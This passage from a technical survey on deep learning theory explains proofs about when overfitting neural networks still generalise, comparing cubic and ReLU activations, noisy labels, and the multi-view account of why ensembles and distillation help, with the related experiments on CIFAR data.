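For q = 3 and N = D²/(2ηε), the final bound is 2ε/5 + ε/5 = 0.6ε, so at least one of the N training steps has a training loss below ε. Up to logarithmic factors, D² is of order m³/‖μ‖², so N is about m³/(ηε‖μ‖²). The theorem doesn't guarantee that the loss falls at every step or that it is lowest at the final step.

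*Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2025) applies the same distance argument to any number of classes. There, each step reduces the squared distance by at least η·L(W) − ηε/2.

The calculation also shows why the noise coefficients stay small compared with the signal. It limits the sum of the training losses over stage 2 to about D²/η. Since gᵢ is never larger than the loss on example i, the total push from each example is limited too. Very little of this push goes into memorisation. With q = 3, a filter that responds to the signal with 1 and to a background with 0.011 has a derivative of 3 for the signal and about 0.0004 for the background. Cao and colleagues find that, if σ₀ is small enough, the bound on the noise coefficients only doubles during stage 2, from σ₀σ_p√d/2 to σ₀σ_p√d.

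If noise memorisation dominates stage 1, the proof is the same, except that the reference network is built from the training backgrounds instead of μ. The training loss again falls below ε, while every γ remains near its starting scale. *Towards Understanding Generalization in DP-GD* (2025), which analyses both ordinary gradient descent and a private version, explains how this outcome depends on σ₀. Memorisation dominates when the signal is weak and σ₀ is above a lower bound. An upper bound on σ₀ ensures that signal learning remains negligible even after the training loss has converged.

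### What changes with the plain ReLU

With the ReLU, the push no longer depends on how strongly a filter responds, so the growth rules lose their last factor and become

A ← A + ‖μ‖² and B ← B + ‖ξ‖²/n.

Both responses now grow linearly with time. The response to the signal reaches 1 after a time of about 1/‖μ‖², and the response to each background does so after about n/‖ξ‖², which is n·SNR² times as long. The starting response, which supplied the extra factor of SNR when q = 3, no longer affects the speed of growth.

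| Activation | Signal length | Signal time | Noise time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(0, z)³ | 0.5 | 800 | 10,000 | 12.5 |
| max(0, z)³ | 0.1 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 0.1 |
| ReLU | 0.5 | 4 | 100 | 25 |
| ReLU | 0.1 | 100 | 100 | 1 |

Under the ReLU, responses grow linearly, so the slower of the signal and background responses also grows substantially. With a signal of length 0.05, the signal response has reached 0.25 when the background responses reach 1. Under the cubic activation, it would have risen by only about 1% from a start of 0.0005. The proof by Cao and colleagues relies on one filter leading the others and on a wide gap between the signal and background responses, and the ReLU produces neither.

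Kou and colleagues instead prove that, for every filter and at every step, γ is of the order of SNR² times the sum of the filter's positive ρ coefficients. They call this the time-invariant coefficient ratio.

Each step adds ‖μ‖² times the sum of gᵢ over the examples whose signal patch activates the filter to the filter's signal coefficient. It adds about σ_p²d times the sum of gᵢ over the examples of the filter's class whose background activates it to the sum of the ρ coefficients. If both groups contain a fixed fraction of the training set and the gᵢ are all of similar size, the ratio of the first addition to the second is of order ‖μ‖²/(σ_p²d), which is SNR². Since this holds at every step, it also holds for the totals.

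For example, suppose there are 100 correctly labelled examples and the SNR is 0.05. About 50 signal patches and 25 backgrounds of the right class activate a given filter. If ρ has reached 2 for each of these 25 backgrounds, the ρ values sum to 50, and γ is about (50/25) × 0.05² × 50 = 0.25.

Kou and colleagues show that the group of activating backgrounds contains at least n/8 examples at the start and never loses one as the filter changes. When a filter responds to the background of an example from its class, training on that example increases the response. If d is large enough, the small overlaps with other patches can't cancel this increase, so a response that starts positive stays positive.

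The other condition, that the gᵢ are of similar size, is harder to guarantee when some labels are wrong. A wrongly labelled example enters the rule for γ with a minus sign, so γ is no longer certain to increase. Suppose that 10 of 100 labels are wrong. For a "car" filter that responds to μ, about 45 correctly labelled cars then increase γ, and about 5 cars labelled "cat" decrease it. If all the gᵢ are equal, γ increases overall. It would decrease if the gᵢ of the wrongly labelled cars were more than nine times as large as those of the others. This is a real possibility, because gᵢ is largest for badly fitted examples, and wrongly labelled examples are the hardest to fit.

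Chatterji and Long bounded the ratio between the gᵢ for linear classifiers, and Frei and colleagues extended the idea to networks with smooth activations. Their technique depends on smoothness, but the ReLU is not smooth at zero, so Kou and colleagues use the decomposition instead. In the regime they study, where n·SNR² is small, the signal contributes little to the margins. The difference between the margins of examples i and k is therefore within 1.75 of the difference between their ρ coefficients, averaged over the filters of each example's class.

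They then show that this difference in averages can't exceed 3.25. When it is below about 2.9, a single small step can't raise it past 3.25. If it is above 2.9 and example i has the larger average, the margin of i is larger by at least 1.17, so gᵢ is at most 0.31 times gₖ. Up to 2.5 times as many filters may respond to the background of i as to that of k, but the total push from i is still less than 0.8 times the push from k, so the difference shrinks as k catches up. Kou and colleagues call this the automatic balance of coefficient updates. It keeps any two margins within 5 of each other, so no gᵢ is more than e⁵, or about 148, times as large as another.

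With these two results, both stages of the proof work for the ReLU. In stage 1, each training background has at least 0.4m filters of the right class that responded to it at the start, and all of them reach ρᵢ ≥ 2. In every filter, γ reaches the order of n·SNR². Stage 2 uses the distance argument with q = 1. Its reference network is built from the training backgrounds because, in this regime, the network fits the training set mainly by memorising. The bounds on test error then use the fixed ratio between γ and ρ.

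A ratio of 148 is too large to guarantee that γ keeps growing when correct labels outnumber wrong ones by only nine to one, as in the example above. The constants that Kou and colleagues give guarantee this growth only if fewer than about 0.3% of the labels are wrong and, for a failure probability of 1%, the training set has more than a million examples. In their simulation, where 10% of the labels were wrong, the largest and smallest margins stayed within 6 of each other over 100 steps, and the network still learned the signal. The proof requires so few wrong labels because it allows for the case in which every wrongly labelled example has the largest possible gᵢ and every correctly labelled one the smallest, whereas the actual growth of γ depends on sums over all the examples.

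## From learned weights to test error

The last part of the proof turns the coefficients γ and ρ into a bound on the loss or the number of mistakes on new photographs. On a new photograph, γ still gives a filter's response to the signal patch, up to a small starting value, but the background ξ is independent of everything in training. For a fixed filter w, the response ⟨w, ξ⟩ is therefore Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ_p‖w‖. Memorising training backgrounds makes filters longer, so they respond more strongly to new backgrounds. The test error depends on how this random response compares with the response to the signal.

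### Two outcomes when q > 2

Cao and colleagues prove two theorems for the activation max(0, z)^q with q > 2. In both, gradient descent brings the training loss below any chosen ε within a stated number of iterations, with probability at least 1 − 1/d.

- If n·SNR^q is at least of constant order, up to logarithmic factors, some filter in each class reaches a γ of constant size. Every ρ stays at or below the order of σ₀σ_p√d, and the test loss is at most 6ε + exp(−n²). This is their Theorem 4.3.
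- If the inverse, 1/(n·SNR^q), is at least of constant order, again up to logarithmic factors, every training background has a filter with a ρ of constant size. Every γ stays near σ₀‖μ‖ or below, and the test loss is at least 0.1. This is their Theorem 4.4.

The bound 6ε comes from comparing a new photograph with a training photograph of the same class. When the network has learned the signal, the rest of each filter has a length of about σ₀√d, hardly more than at the start. Its response to a new background then has a standard deviation of about σ₀σ_p√d. For q = 3, the conditions on σ₀ keep this below about 1/(m²n), which is 1/10,000 for 100 examples and 10 filters per class. So almost certainly no filter's response to the new background exceeds 1/2, and the same limit holds for the training backgrounds. The two photographs have the same signal terms, so their margins differ by at most 1.

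Changing the margin by 1 multiplies exp(−margin) by at most e, and exp(−margin) is at most twice the logistic loss on a well-fitted example. The test loss is therefore at most 2e ≈ 5.4 times the training loss, which Cao and colleagues round up to 6. This comparison needs a well-fitted training photograph from each class, but they prove only that there is one in the whole training set. Each class has at least a quarter of the examples, so fixing this may raise the constant 6 but doesn't change the conclusion.

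The term exp(−n²) accounts for the rare backgrounds that line up with a filter. Such backgrounds are exponentially unlikely, and the loss on one grows only as a power of its length. With 100 examples the term is exp(−10,000), so the test loss essentially follows the training loss. Standard generalisation bounds typically shrink only like 1/√n and, as Cao and colleagues point out, are uninformative when n is as small as a power of log d.

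When the network memorises instead, it has a large margin on each training photograph because some filter has stored that photograph's background. No filter has stored the background of a new photograph, so the filters' responses to it are at most of order σ₀σ_p√d + n/√d, which is small because d is so large. Their responses to the signal are small too. With probability at least 1/2, neither half of the network outputs more than 1, so the margin is at most 1 and the loss is at least log(1 + 1/e) ≈ 0.31. The average test loss is therefore at least about 0.16, which is above the stated lower bound of 0.1. That bound applies at every step up to the deadline, so stopping earlier would not get the test loss below it.

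### A large test loss without mistakes

A small test loss guarantees a small test error. The loss on a mislabelled photograph is at least log 2 ≈ 0.69, so a network with a test loss of 0.06 mislabels at most 8.7% of new photographs. But a network can have a high test loss without making any mistakes. If its margin is 0.5 on every new photograph, its test loss is 0.47 and its test error is zero. The memorisation theorem of Cao and colleagues therefore proves that the network is not confident about new photographs, but not how often it mislabels them.

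A network that memorises noise is probably wrong on about half of test examples. If the SNR is 0.1, a random filter responds about ten times as strongly to a background as to the signal, and the cubic activation increases this ratio to about a thousand. Memorisation barely raises the signal response, so the background determines nearly every prediction. But this is an estimate from the sizes of the coefficients, and the theorem contains no lower bound on the 0-1 loss.

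When some labels are wrong, a network can also have the best possible test error but a test loss that is far from optimal. Suppose that 10% of labels are wrong and that a network recognises every car and cat with a margin of 5. Its test error is 10%, the lowest possible, but its test loss is 0.51 because each wrongly labelled photograph has a loss of about 5. A less confident network could reduce the test loss to 0.33. Error is therefore the natural quantity to bound for networks trained on wrong labels.

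### The ReLU theorem

Kou and colleagues bound the error directly. Their Theorem 4.2 covers the ordinary ReLU and a small label-flip rate p. With high probability, gradient descent reaches a training loss of ε after about mn/(ηεσ_p²d) steps, up to logarithmic factors, and then one of two bounds applies:

- If n‖μ‖⁴ ≥ C₁σ_p⁴d, the test error is at most p + exp(−n‖μ‖⁴/(C₂σ_p⁴d)).
- If n‖μ‖⁴ ≤ C₃σ_p⁴d, the test error is at least p + 0.1.

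C₁, C₂ and C₃ are unspecified constants. The bounds still hold if training continues, up to the maximum time T\* in the theorem.

In this theorem, overfitting is benign above the threshold and harmful below it. In both cases the network fits every training label, including the wrong ones, so its training error is zero. Its test error is at least p, so the gap between the two can't vanish. The proof therefore can't use a standard argument that bounds this gap by a small quantity, and has to use what gradient descent learned.

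### Where the threshold comes from

The threshold follows from two estimates.

1. The signal response. Under the ReLU, γ is of the order of SNR² times the sum of a filter's positive ρ coefficients. By the end of training, that sum is of order n, up to logarithmic factors. The response to the signal patch of a new photograph is therefore of order n·SNR².
2. The leakage of memorised noise. The memorised part of a filter is a sum of about n vectors ρᵢξᵢ/‖ξᵢ‖², each with a length of about 1/(σ_p√d). They are almost perpendicular, so by Pythagoras their sum has a length of about √n/(σ_p√d). Multiplying by σ_p gives the typical response to a new background, √(n/d).

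Dividing the signal response by the leakage gives

n·SNR² / √(n/d) = √(nd)·SNR²,

and the square of this ratio is n·d·SNR⁴, which equals n‖μ‖⁴/(σ_p⁴d). The probability that a Gaussian variable exceeds k standard deviations is roughly exp(−k²/2), so the squared ratio appears in the exponent of the error bound.

More examples help because the signal response grows like n, while the leakage grows only like √n. Every example adds to the same direction μ, but the memorised backgrounds point in unrelated directions, so their effects on a new background mostly cancel.

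The rigorous version has to handle all the filters together. Suppose the new photograph shows a car. The network can only get it wrong if the "cat" filters respond to the background more strongly than the "car" filters respond to μ. (The "car" filters may also respond to the background, but that only helps.) The average response of a ReLU filter to a new background is about 0.4 times σ_p‖w‖, and above the threshold the signal response is larger than the sum of these averages, so a mistake requires an unusually large fluctuation. The total response of the "cat" filters can't change quickly as the background changes, and by a standard inequality for such functions of Gaussian vectors, large fluctuations are exponentially unlikely.

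Kou and colleagues also check that the memorised noise determines the length of a filter. The starting weights add little length because σ₀ is small. The signal part has length γ/‖μ‖, about √n·SNR times that of the memorised part, so its length is at most of the same order when n·SNR² is bounded by a constant.

If each recorded label is wrong with probability p and the network misjudges what a photograph shows with probability e, the network's answer differs from the recorded label with probability p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = p + (1 − 2p)e. With p = 0.1 and e = 0.05, for example, the test error is 0.14.

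### Why the error stays high below the threshold

The second half of the theorem needs its own argument, because an upper bound that gets worse as the signal weakens doesn't prove that the network fails. Let g(ξ) be the total response of the "car" filters to a background minus that of the "cat" filters. If |g(ξ)| is larger than the signal's contribution, the background determines the network's answer whether the photograph shows a car or a cat, so the answer is wrong for one of the two labels. Both labels are equally likely, so the probability that the network misclassifies a new photograph is at least half the probability that |g(ξ)| exceeds the signal's contribution.

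To show that this happens often, Kou and colleagues shift the background slightly by a vector v. They compute v by adding up all the training backgrounds labelled "car" and multiplying the sum by a constant times SNR². (If the "cat" filters have learned more of the signal, they use the "cat" backgrounds instead.) The "car" filters have memorised these backgrounds, so adding v changes g by several times the signal's contribution. At least one of the four backgrounds ξ, ξ + v, −ξ and −ξ + v must therefore override the signal, because g could not change that much if it were small for all four.

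However, v is short. Its length is of order σ_p·√(nd)·SNR², which contains the same ratio as before, and below the threshold it is at most 0.06σ_p. Moving a Gaussian distribution by this distance changes the probability of any event by at most 0.03, so all four backgrounds override the signal with nearly the same probability. At least one of the four always does, so ξ itself does so with probability at least 0.25 − 0.03 = 0.22. The network misclassifies at least 11% of new photographs, and its test error is at least p + 0.11(1 − 2p), which is at least p + 0.1 if p is below 1/22.

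The figure 0.1 from this argument is only a lower bound on the test error. The real error may be much higher, and with no signal a network could only guess.

### The same data under both rules

When n = 100, d = 10,000 and the SNR is 0.1, the cubic activation gives n·SNR³ = 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. This is below 1, so we expect memorisation. The ReLU gives n·d·SNR⁴ = 1,000,000 × 0.0001 = 100, which is well above 1, so we expect benign overfitting. The signal response is about 1 and the leakage is about 0.1.

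| SNR | Signal response n·SNR² (ReLU) | Leakage √(n/d) (ReLU) | n·d·SNR⁴ (ReLU) | n·SNR³ (cubic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.0008 |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 6.25 | 0.0125 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 100 | 0.1 |

If we treat the leakage as a single Gaussian variable with a standard deviation of 0.1, the probability that it exceeds the signal response is about 34% in the first row, 0.6% in the second and negligible in the third. With this n and d, the ReLU quantity passes 1 at an SNR of about 0.03 and the cubic quantity at about 0.22, so the two rules give different results between those values.

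The rules differ because they compare different things. The quantity n·SNR³ compares how fast the network learns the signal with how fast it fits the backgrounds during training. With the cubic activation, the response to whichever is learned more slowly stays close to its tiny starting value, so a network that fits the backgrounds first barely responds to the signal in new photographs.

With the ReLU, a network that fits its training labels mainly through memorised backgrounds still builds up a signal response of order n·SNR². On a new photograph, this response only has to exceed the leakage, which is much smaller than the order-1 response to a memorised background. In the second row of the table, the signal response is a quarter of the response to a memorised background but 2.5 times the leakage.

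These numbers illustrate the two rules, but neither theorem covers them. The theorems' constants are unspecified, and d = 10,000 fails both of the dimension conditions given earlier. The theorem of Kou and colleagues also requires n·SNR² to be small, but it is 1 in the third row.

The logarithmic factors also matter. With a failure probability of 1% and starting responses to noise of about 0.01, the cubic memorisation theorem requires 1/(n·SNR³), which is 10 in the example, to exceed about 7,000 times an unspecified constant.

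The disagreement remains when n and d are large. Suppose that d is at least of order m⁴n⁴ and the SNR is slightly below 1/√n. Then n·SNR³ is about 1/√n, which is small, while n·d·SNR⁴ is about d/n, which is very large. Both theorems cover the same data here, except that Kou and colleagues allow the noise a small component along μ. The cubic network memorises and has a test loss of at least 0.1, whereas the ReLU network reaches a test error close to p.

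The SNR of the data alone therefore doesn't determine whether overfitting is benign. *Benign Overfitting under Heterogeneous Input Fusion* (2026) makes the same point about classifiers that fit their training data perfectly on inputs combined from several sources. It defines the fitted classifier's effective signal-to-noise ratio as the squared signal that survives training divided by the squared noise that contaminates the result. Overfitting is benign when this ratio grows without limit. Combining sources can make the label easier to predict in principle but lower this ratio, because the fitted classifier may retain less signal or pick up more noise. In the two-patch example, the data have an SNR of 0.1, but the squared ratio of signal response to leakage in the trained ReLU network is about 100.

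### Simulations

Kou and colleagues tested their threshold on artificial data generated as in the theorem. They fixed the training set at 20 examples, the label-flip rate p at 0.1 and σ_p at 1, and varied the dimension d from 100 to 1,100 and the signal length ‖μ‖ from 1 to 11. For each combination, they trained a ReLU network with 10 filters per class for 100 steps of gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.1, starting from PyTorch's default random weights. The training loss was below 0.01 in every setting. They estimated each test error from 1,000 new examples and plotted the results as a heat map over d and ‖μ‖. A second map separates the settings with test error above 0.2 from those below it. This cutoff equals p + 0.1, the theorem's lower bound.

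Over this grid, n‖μ‖⁴/(σ_p⁴d) ranges from about 0.02 (a signal of length 1 in 1,100 dimensions) to about 2,900 (a signal of length 11 in 100 dimensions). The network fits the training data in every case, but its test error is high in some cases and low in others. In the run described earlier, with a signal of length 5 in 100 dimensions, the quantity is 125, which is consistent with the optimal test error the network reached.

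The theorem also predicts that the signal length needed for a low error grows like the fourth root of d, so it should rise by a factor of about 1.8 between 100 and 1,100 dimensions. The experiment can't test how this length depends on n, because every run used 20 training examples. Each error was estimated from 1,000 test examples, so it is uncertain by about one percentage point when it is near 0.1, and by more when it is near 0.5.

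Much of the grid lies outside the theorem's conditions. For example, the theorem assumes that n·SNR² is small, but it is about 24 for a signal of length 11 in 100 dimensions. The simulations are therefore better evidence that the two outcomes occur beyond the proven range than that the theorem's constants are realistic.

### Signal and noise in one vector

*Benign Overfitting without Linearity* (Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett, 2022), written at the same time as Cao and colleagues' work, finds the same threshold in a model that adds the signal and noise together instead of using patches. Each input is x = ŷμ + z, where ŷ is the true label and z is random noise with independent coordinates, for example standard Gaussian. An adversary may choose which labels to corrupt after seeing the inputs, but may corrupt at most a small fraction p of them overall.

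Their network is fully connected and uses a smoothed version of the leaky ReLU, which has a positive slope for negative inputs as well. Every neuron therefore responds to every example throughout training. They prove that gradient descent fits all the training labels, including the corrupted ones, and that the test error is at most

p + 2·exp(−n‖μ‖⁴/(Cd)).

For σ_p = 1, this is the exponent of Kou and colleagues apart from the constant.

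Frei and colleagues argue similarly. They divide the average margin on correctly labelled new examples by the length of the whole weight vector, and show that the result is at least of order ‖μ‖²√(n/d), which is again √(nd)·SNR². The length of the weight vector limits how fast the network's output can change with its input, so if this normalised margin is large, the margin on a new example rarely falls far enough below its average to become negative. The lower bound on the margin relies on their bound on the ratio between the gᵢ.

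| | Cao and colleagues | Kou and colleagues | Frei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | ReLU to the power q > 2 | ReLU | Smoothed leaky ReLU |
| Signal and noise | Separate patches | Separate patches | Added together |
| Wrong labels | None | Random | Chosen by an adversary |
| Result above the threshold | Small test loss | Error close to p | Error close to p |
| Result below the threshold | Test loss of at least 0.1 | Error of at least p + 0.1 | None for this network |

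Frei and colleagues allow networks of any width, even a single neuron, whereas Cao and colleagues need the dimension to grow with the width. But the training time in Frei and colleagues' result grows like 1/ε², compared with 1/ε for Kou and colleagues, and they require much smaller initial weights. The first gradient step is then larger than the initial weights, which takes the network out of the kernel regime.

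Frei and colleagues' theorem gives only an upper bound on the test error. When n‖μ‖⁴ is small compared with d, the bound exceeds 1 and places no limit on the error, but this doesn't show that the trained network does badly. To judge the bound, they use an earlier result by Giraud and Verzelen on Gaussian data with correct labels. It implies that, for the signal lengths the theorem covers, no learning method can guarantee an error below c·exp(−c′n‖μ‖⁴/d), where c and c′ are constants. The exponent is therefore the best possible up to a constant factor. When n‖μ‖⁴ is small compared with d, the training set in this model contains too little information about μ for any method, including gradient descent, to guarantee a low error.

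In the two-patch model, by contrast, one patch of every training photograph is exactly μ or −μ. A program that searched for recurring patches would therefore find μ after two or three examples, however weak the signal, and could then use the labels to determine its sign. When the ReLU network of Kou and colleagues has a test error of at least p + 0.1, the training set contains the information needed to identify μ, but gradient descent on this network fails to use it.

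## Several orthogonal features per class

In the two-patch model each class has a single feature, but real objects usually have several recognisable parts. Allen-Zhu and Li analysed this case in 2020, for features that are orthogonal to one another. They wanted to explain why ensembles work. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, averaging the outputs of ten networks that differ only in their random seed gives about five percentage points more accuracy than a single network. Each of the ten fits the training set perfectly, and their test accuracies differ by only a few tenths of a point, so the gain doesn't come from good runs making up for bad ones.

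### The multi-view model

There are k classes, and each class i has two features, v_{i,1} and v_{i,2}. All 2k feature vectors have length 1 and are orthogonal. An example consists of k² patches, which contain:

- the features of its own class, each in a few patches and usually with a total weight of at least 1;
- a few stray features of other classes, with a total weight of at most 0.4 each;
- slight traces of every feature, with weights of at most k^(−1.5), and Gaussian noise.

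Most examples are "multi-view", meaning that both features of their class are clearly present. The rest are "single-view": one of the two features has only a small weight ρ, and the stray features are weaker too. A photograph of a car from the side shows wheels and a headlight, whereas one from the front may show both headlights and only a sliver of wheel. Let λ be the share of single-view examples. (Allen-Zhu and Li call it μ, the symbol used here for the signal.)

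The data includes the slight traces so that linear classifiers fail. With 100 classes there are 10,000 patches, and traces of 0.001 in each can add up to 10, far more than the feature's own weight of about 1. The network therefore uses a smoothed ReLU, which behaves like z^q for small responses and like the ordinary ReLU for large ones. With q = 4, a response of 0.001 shrinks to about 10^(−12), and 10,000 of them add up to only about 10^(−8).

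### Why one network learns one feature per class

The power q > 2 also sets up a race like the one between signal and noise in the analysis of Cao and colleagues, except that the two features of a class now compete with each other. Let A be the strongest alignment of any filter of the class with the first feature, and B the strongest alignment with the second. For q = 4, and leaving out constants, the early updates are

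A ← A + S₁A³ and B ← B + S₂B³,

where S₁ and S₂ measure how strongly the features appear in the training data. Suppose that S₁ = S₂ = 1 and that the random starting weights give A = 0.010 and B = 0.009. When A reaches 1, B has reached only 0.021. A lead of about 10% has become a lead of almost fifty to one.

The time A needs is about 1/(2S₁A₀²), where A₀ is its starting value, so the feature with the larger √S·A₀ wins. A feature that appears more strongly has an advantage, but a weaker one can still win if its random starting alignment is large enough. For example, if two features have weights of 1.2 and 1 and each occupies one patch, S differs by a factor of 1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07, and the weaker feature wins if its best starting alignment is more than 1.44 times as large as the stronger one's. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that one of the two features gets a decisive lead in almost every class, and that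 the weaker one has a non-negligible chance of winning.

Once the network has learned wheels, the multi-view cars have large margins and hardly affect the gradient, so the alignment with headlights stays near its starting size. Only the cars photographed from the front still produce a sizeable gradient, and there are few of them. In one set of parameters that the theorem allows, the training set contains about k^1.2 single-view examples. For 100 classes that is about 250 examples, of which roughly one per class lacks the feature the network has learned.

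The network fits these leftover examples by memorising noise in the patch that contains the sliver of wheel. A filter that has learned wheels responds weakly to that patch, and gradient descent then moves the filter along everything in it, including the noise. The headlights are much more prominent in the photograph, but no filter has learned them yet. With 100 classes and the same parameters, the response to the sliver is about 0.4 and the response to the headlights about 0.1. Gradient descent's push on a filter depends on the cube of the response, so it is about 64 times as strong in the sliver's patch, ignoring logarithmic factors. The filter picks up more of that patch's noise until the network labels the photograph correctly.

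The memorised noise does not help the network classify a new photograph of a car from the front. Only the sliver of wheel favours "car", and the stray features of other classes outweigh it. The network misclassifies new single-view examples that lack the feature it learned. These are about half of all new single-view examples, so its test error is close to λ/2. In the earlier illustration, λ is 20% and the network reaches 90% test accuracy.

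The theorem holds only when there are enough classes for the stray features to outweigh the sliver. In the main text, the sliver's weight is ρ = k^(−0.01), where k is the number of classes, so it is still 0.95 for 100 classes. If the stray features have a weight of 1/log k, they outweigh the sliver only beyond about 10^281 classes. The appendix also allows ρ = k^(−0.2), for which a few hundred thousand classes are enough. The mechanism in the proof may still operate in ordinary image classifiers, but the theorem doesn't cover a data set with 100 classes.

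### What orthogonality does in the proof

The race above can treat A and B as separate quantities because the features are orthogonal. A gradient step adds multiples of the patches to a filter w, so it changes ⟨w, v⟩ for a feature v only through the inner products of those patches with v. Any other feature in a patch contributes nothing to this change, because it is orthogonal to v. The change therefore comes from the patches that contain v, plus small errors from the traces and the Gaussian noise.

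Allen-Zhu and Li bound these errors and obtain one rule for the strongest alignment Λ in each class:

Λ ← Λ + (a constant)·(η/k)·σ′(Λ).

The factor 1/k appears because only one example in k belongs to the class. The rule involves no other feature and holds until Λ approaches a constant size. The proof can therefore compare the two features of a class using only their starting alignments and their strengths in the data.

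The features still affect one another through the loss. When a filter learns wheels, the error on car photographs shrinks, and so do the updates towards headlights. This effect is weak early in training, when the network's predictions are still uncertain on every example, but later it stops the second feature from growing. If the features overlapped, each step towards one would also move the filter along the other, and we could no longer track each alignment separately. Allen-Zhu and Li remark that their result extends easily to "incoherent" features, which are nearly orthogonal, but they write out the proof only for exactly orthogonal ones.

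### Ensembles and distillation

If both features of a class are equally strong, each network learns either one with probability 1/2, independently of the other networks. The chance that all L members of an ensemble miss a given feature is 2^(−L), so the expected test error is about λ·2^(−L). Using ten networks instead of one would reduce this error from about λ/2 to about λ/1000.

In an ensemble, the members that lack a feature must not outvote those that have it. Suppose only two networks out of ten recognise headlights, and a car photographed from the front also contains a stray cat feature of weight 0.1. The two networks add about 2 to the total score for "car", while all ten together add at most 1 to the score for "cat". Averaging the outputs therefore classifies the photograph correctly, even though a majority vote might not.

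Knowledge distillation trains one new network, the student, to match the ensemble's outputs on the training set as well as the true labels. This can teach the student features that the labels alone would not. Suppose the student recognises cats by their ears but not by their eyes, and the headlights of some cars look a little like a cat's eyes. The ensemble gives these cars a small score for "cat". The student can reproduce this score only by learning to recognise the eyes, even though it already labels every training photograph correctly. In a simplified version of the model with two classes, about half of the car photographs contain this resemblance, so the student has many examples to learn from.

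Self-distillation uses a single network as the teacher. Two independent networks together learn three quarters of the features on average, so a network that adds the teacher's features to its own should have an error of about λ/4. The theorem for this case assumes that the two features of each class are about equally strong.

The table compares the theorems with Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments on CIFAR-100. ResNet-28-2 is a residual network with 28 layers and twice the standard width. The kernel model is a smaller residual network in the kernel regime.

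| | Test error in the theorems | ResNet-28-2 accuracy | Kernel model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.49λ to 0.51λ | 76.38% | 31.90% |
| Ensemble | At most 0.01λ | 81.13% | 38.32% |
| Sum of networks, trained jointly | Not covered | 73.18% | 41.47% |
| Distilled from the ensemble | At most 0.01λ | 79.03% | 31.38% |
| Self-distilled | At most 0.26λ | 78.12% | 27.64% |

(The formal statements for the ensemble and the distilled network give an even smaller bound, 0.001λ.)

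Training ten ResNet-28-2 networks jointly as one large sum didn't help, although the sum has as many weights as the ensemble. The theory suggests this is because the parts of the sum share one loss, so once one part has learned wheels, the push towards headlights disappears for all of them. Accordingly, the theorem for single networks holds for any number of filters per class from a power of log k up to k. But it gives no reason for the sum to do worse than a single network.

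The kernel model shows the opposite pattern. Its features are random and fixed, so ten models together have more features than one, and training their sum finds the best combination. Distilling the ensemble into a single kernel model failed because that model doesn't contain the features of the other nine.

The theory predicts the order of the gains better than their sizes. In the theorems, a distilled network recovers nearly all of the ensemble's advantage and a self-distilled one about half. On CIFAR-100, ResNet-28-2 recovered 56% with distillation and 37% with self-distillation. The ensemble removed only a fifth of the single network's errors, so most mistakes on real photographs must have causes that the theory doesn't cover.

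### Do real photographs have several views?

Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, had already compared the predictions of networks trained independently from different random starts and found that the networks tend to settle on distinct functions. This doesn't show that each network has learned a different part of a car, but Allen-Zhu and Li offered several kinds of evidence for that more specific explanation.

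Heat maps showed that ten networks used different parts of the same car photographs. In a second experiment, the researchers trained new networks on only some of the channels in the intermediate output of an already trained residual network. For one version of ResNet-28-2, single networks that received an eighth of the channels reached 69.21% accuracy, compared with 76.12% for networks that received all of them. An ensemble of eight such networks, each with a different eighth, reached 78.20%, almost as much as the 79.63% of an ordinary ensemble. Much of the information needed to classify a photograph is therefore present several times over. But these channels come from a network that had already learned to classify the images, so they are not views of the raw photograph. Blending the channels in groups of eight, instead of dividing them up, lowered the ensemble's accuracy to 72.90%, which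 is hard to reconcile with the claim that ensemble accuracy hardly changes.

A third experiment used artificial Gaussian inputs, which have no separate views. Ensembles brought almost no benefit, even when some labels were wrong. Each ensemble was compared with the best of ten single networks rather than their average, which understates any benefit, but the single networks differed too little for this to hide a gain of several points.

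The researchers also distilled the CIFAR-100 ensemble into ten separate students. If each student has learned most of the features, averaging the students should add little. For ResNet-28-2, averaging the students added 1.4 points, while averaging the original networks added 4.8. This tests the theory fairly directly, and the result agrees with it.

*Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025) cites the multi-view account as theory that helps explain why ensembling and distillation work. Two later studies tested the account and found problems with it.

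**Repeated self-distillation.** *Revisiting Self-Distillation* (Pham, Cho and colleagues, 2022) found that self-distillation helps even when the teacher is well trained. It raised a well-tuned ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 76.30% to 77.73%, and from 78.22% to 80.71% with stronger data augmentation (random changes to the training images).

They then argued that if each student adds its own features to its teacher's, each round should produce a better student. On CIFAR-10 they ran three rounds in 12 settings, varying the architecture, the augmentation and the weight on the true labels. The first round raised accuracy in 11 settings, but all three rounds raised it in only two. In one typical setting without the stronger augmentation, accuracy went from 95.57% to 95.80% after the first round, then to 95.58% and 95.62%.

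This is evidence against the simple picture of accumulating features, but weaker than it seems. If the theory's error halves with each round, a first gain of 0.23 points should be followed by gains of only about 0.12 and 0.06. Such gains would be hard to detect, because the three runs in each setting typically varied by about 0.1 points. Still, the second round in this example lost nearly everything the first had gained, which the theory doesn't predict. Allen-Zhu and Li had reported that repeated rounds add very little, and their theorem covers only one round.

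Pham and colleagues also distilled ensembles of two to nine networks. Larger ensembles produced better students, as the multi-view account predicts, but no student matched its ensemble. Pham and colleagues saw this gap as contradicting the account. It does show that the student fails to learn everything the ensemble has learned, but the CIFAR-100 results of 2020 already showed the same gap.

Their alternative explanation is that self-distillation leads to flatter minima, where small changes to the weights raise the loss only slightly, but flatness doesn't reliably explain the gains either. They measured flatness by the curvature of the loss. On CIFAR-10, the first student was flatter than its teacher and later students were not consistently flatter, which matches the pattern in accuracy. However, networks trained with a method designed to seek flat minima were less flat than the students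 and often more accurate. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, the first student was more accurate than its teacher (95.94% against 95.23%) but slightly less flat on both of their measures.

In *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features*, Jiang, Baek and Kolter (2023) trained 20 ResNet-18 networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10 and took the 50 main directions of variation in each network's last hidden layer. They counted directions from different networks as one feature if the directions responded to the same images, which left 680 features. They treated an image as containing a feature if the feature's response to it passed a threshold.

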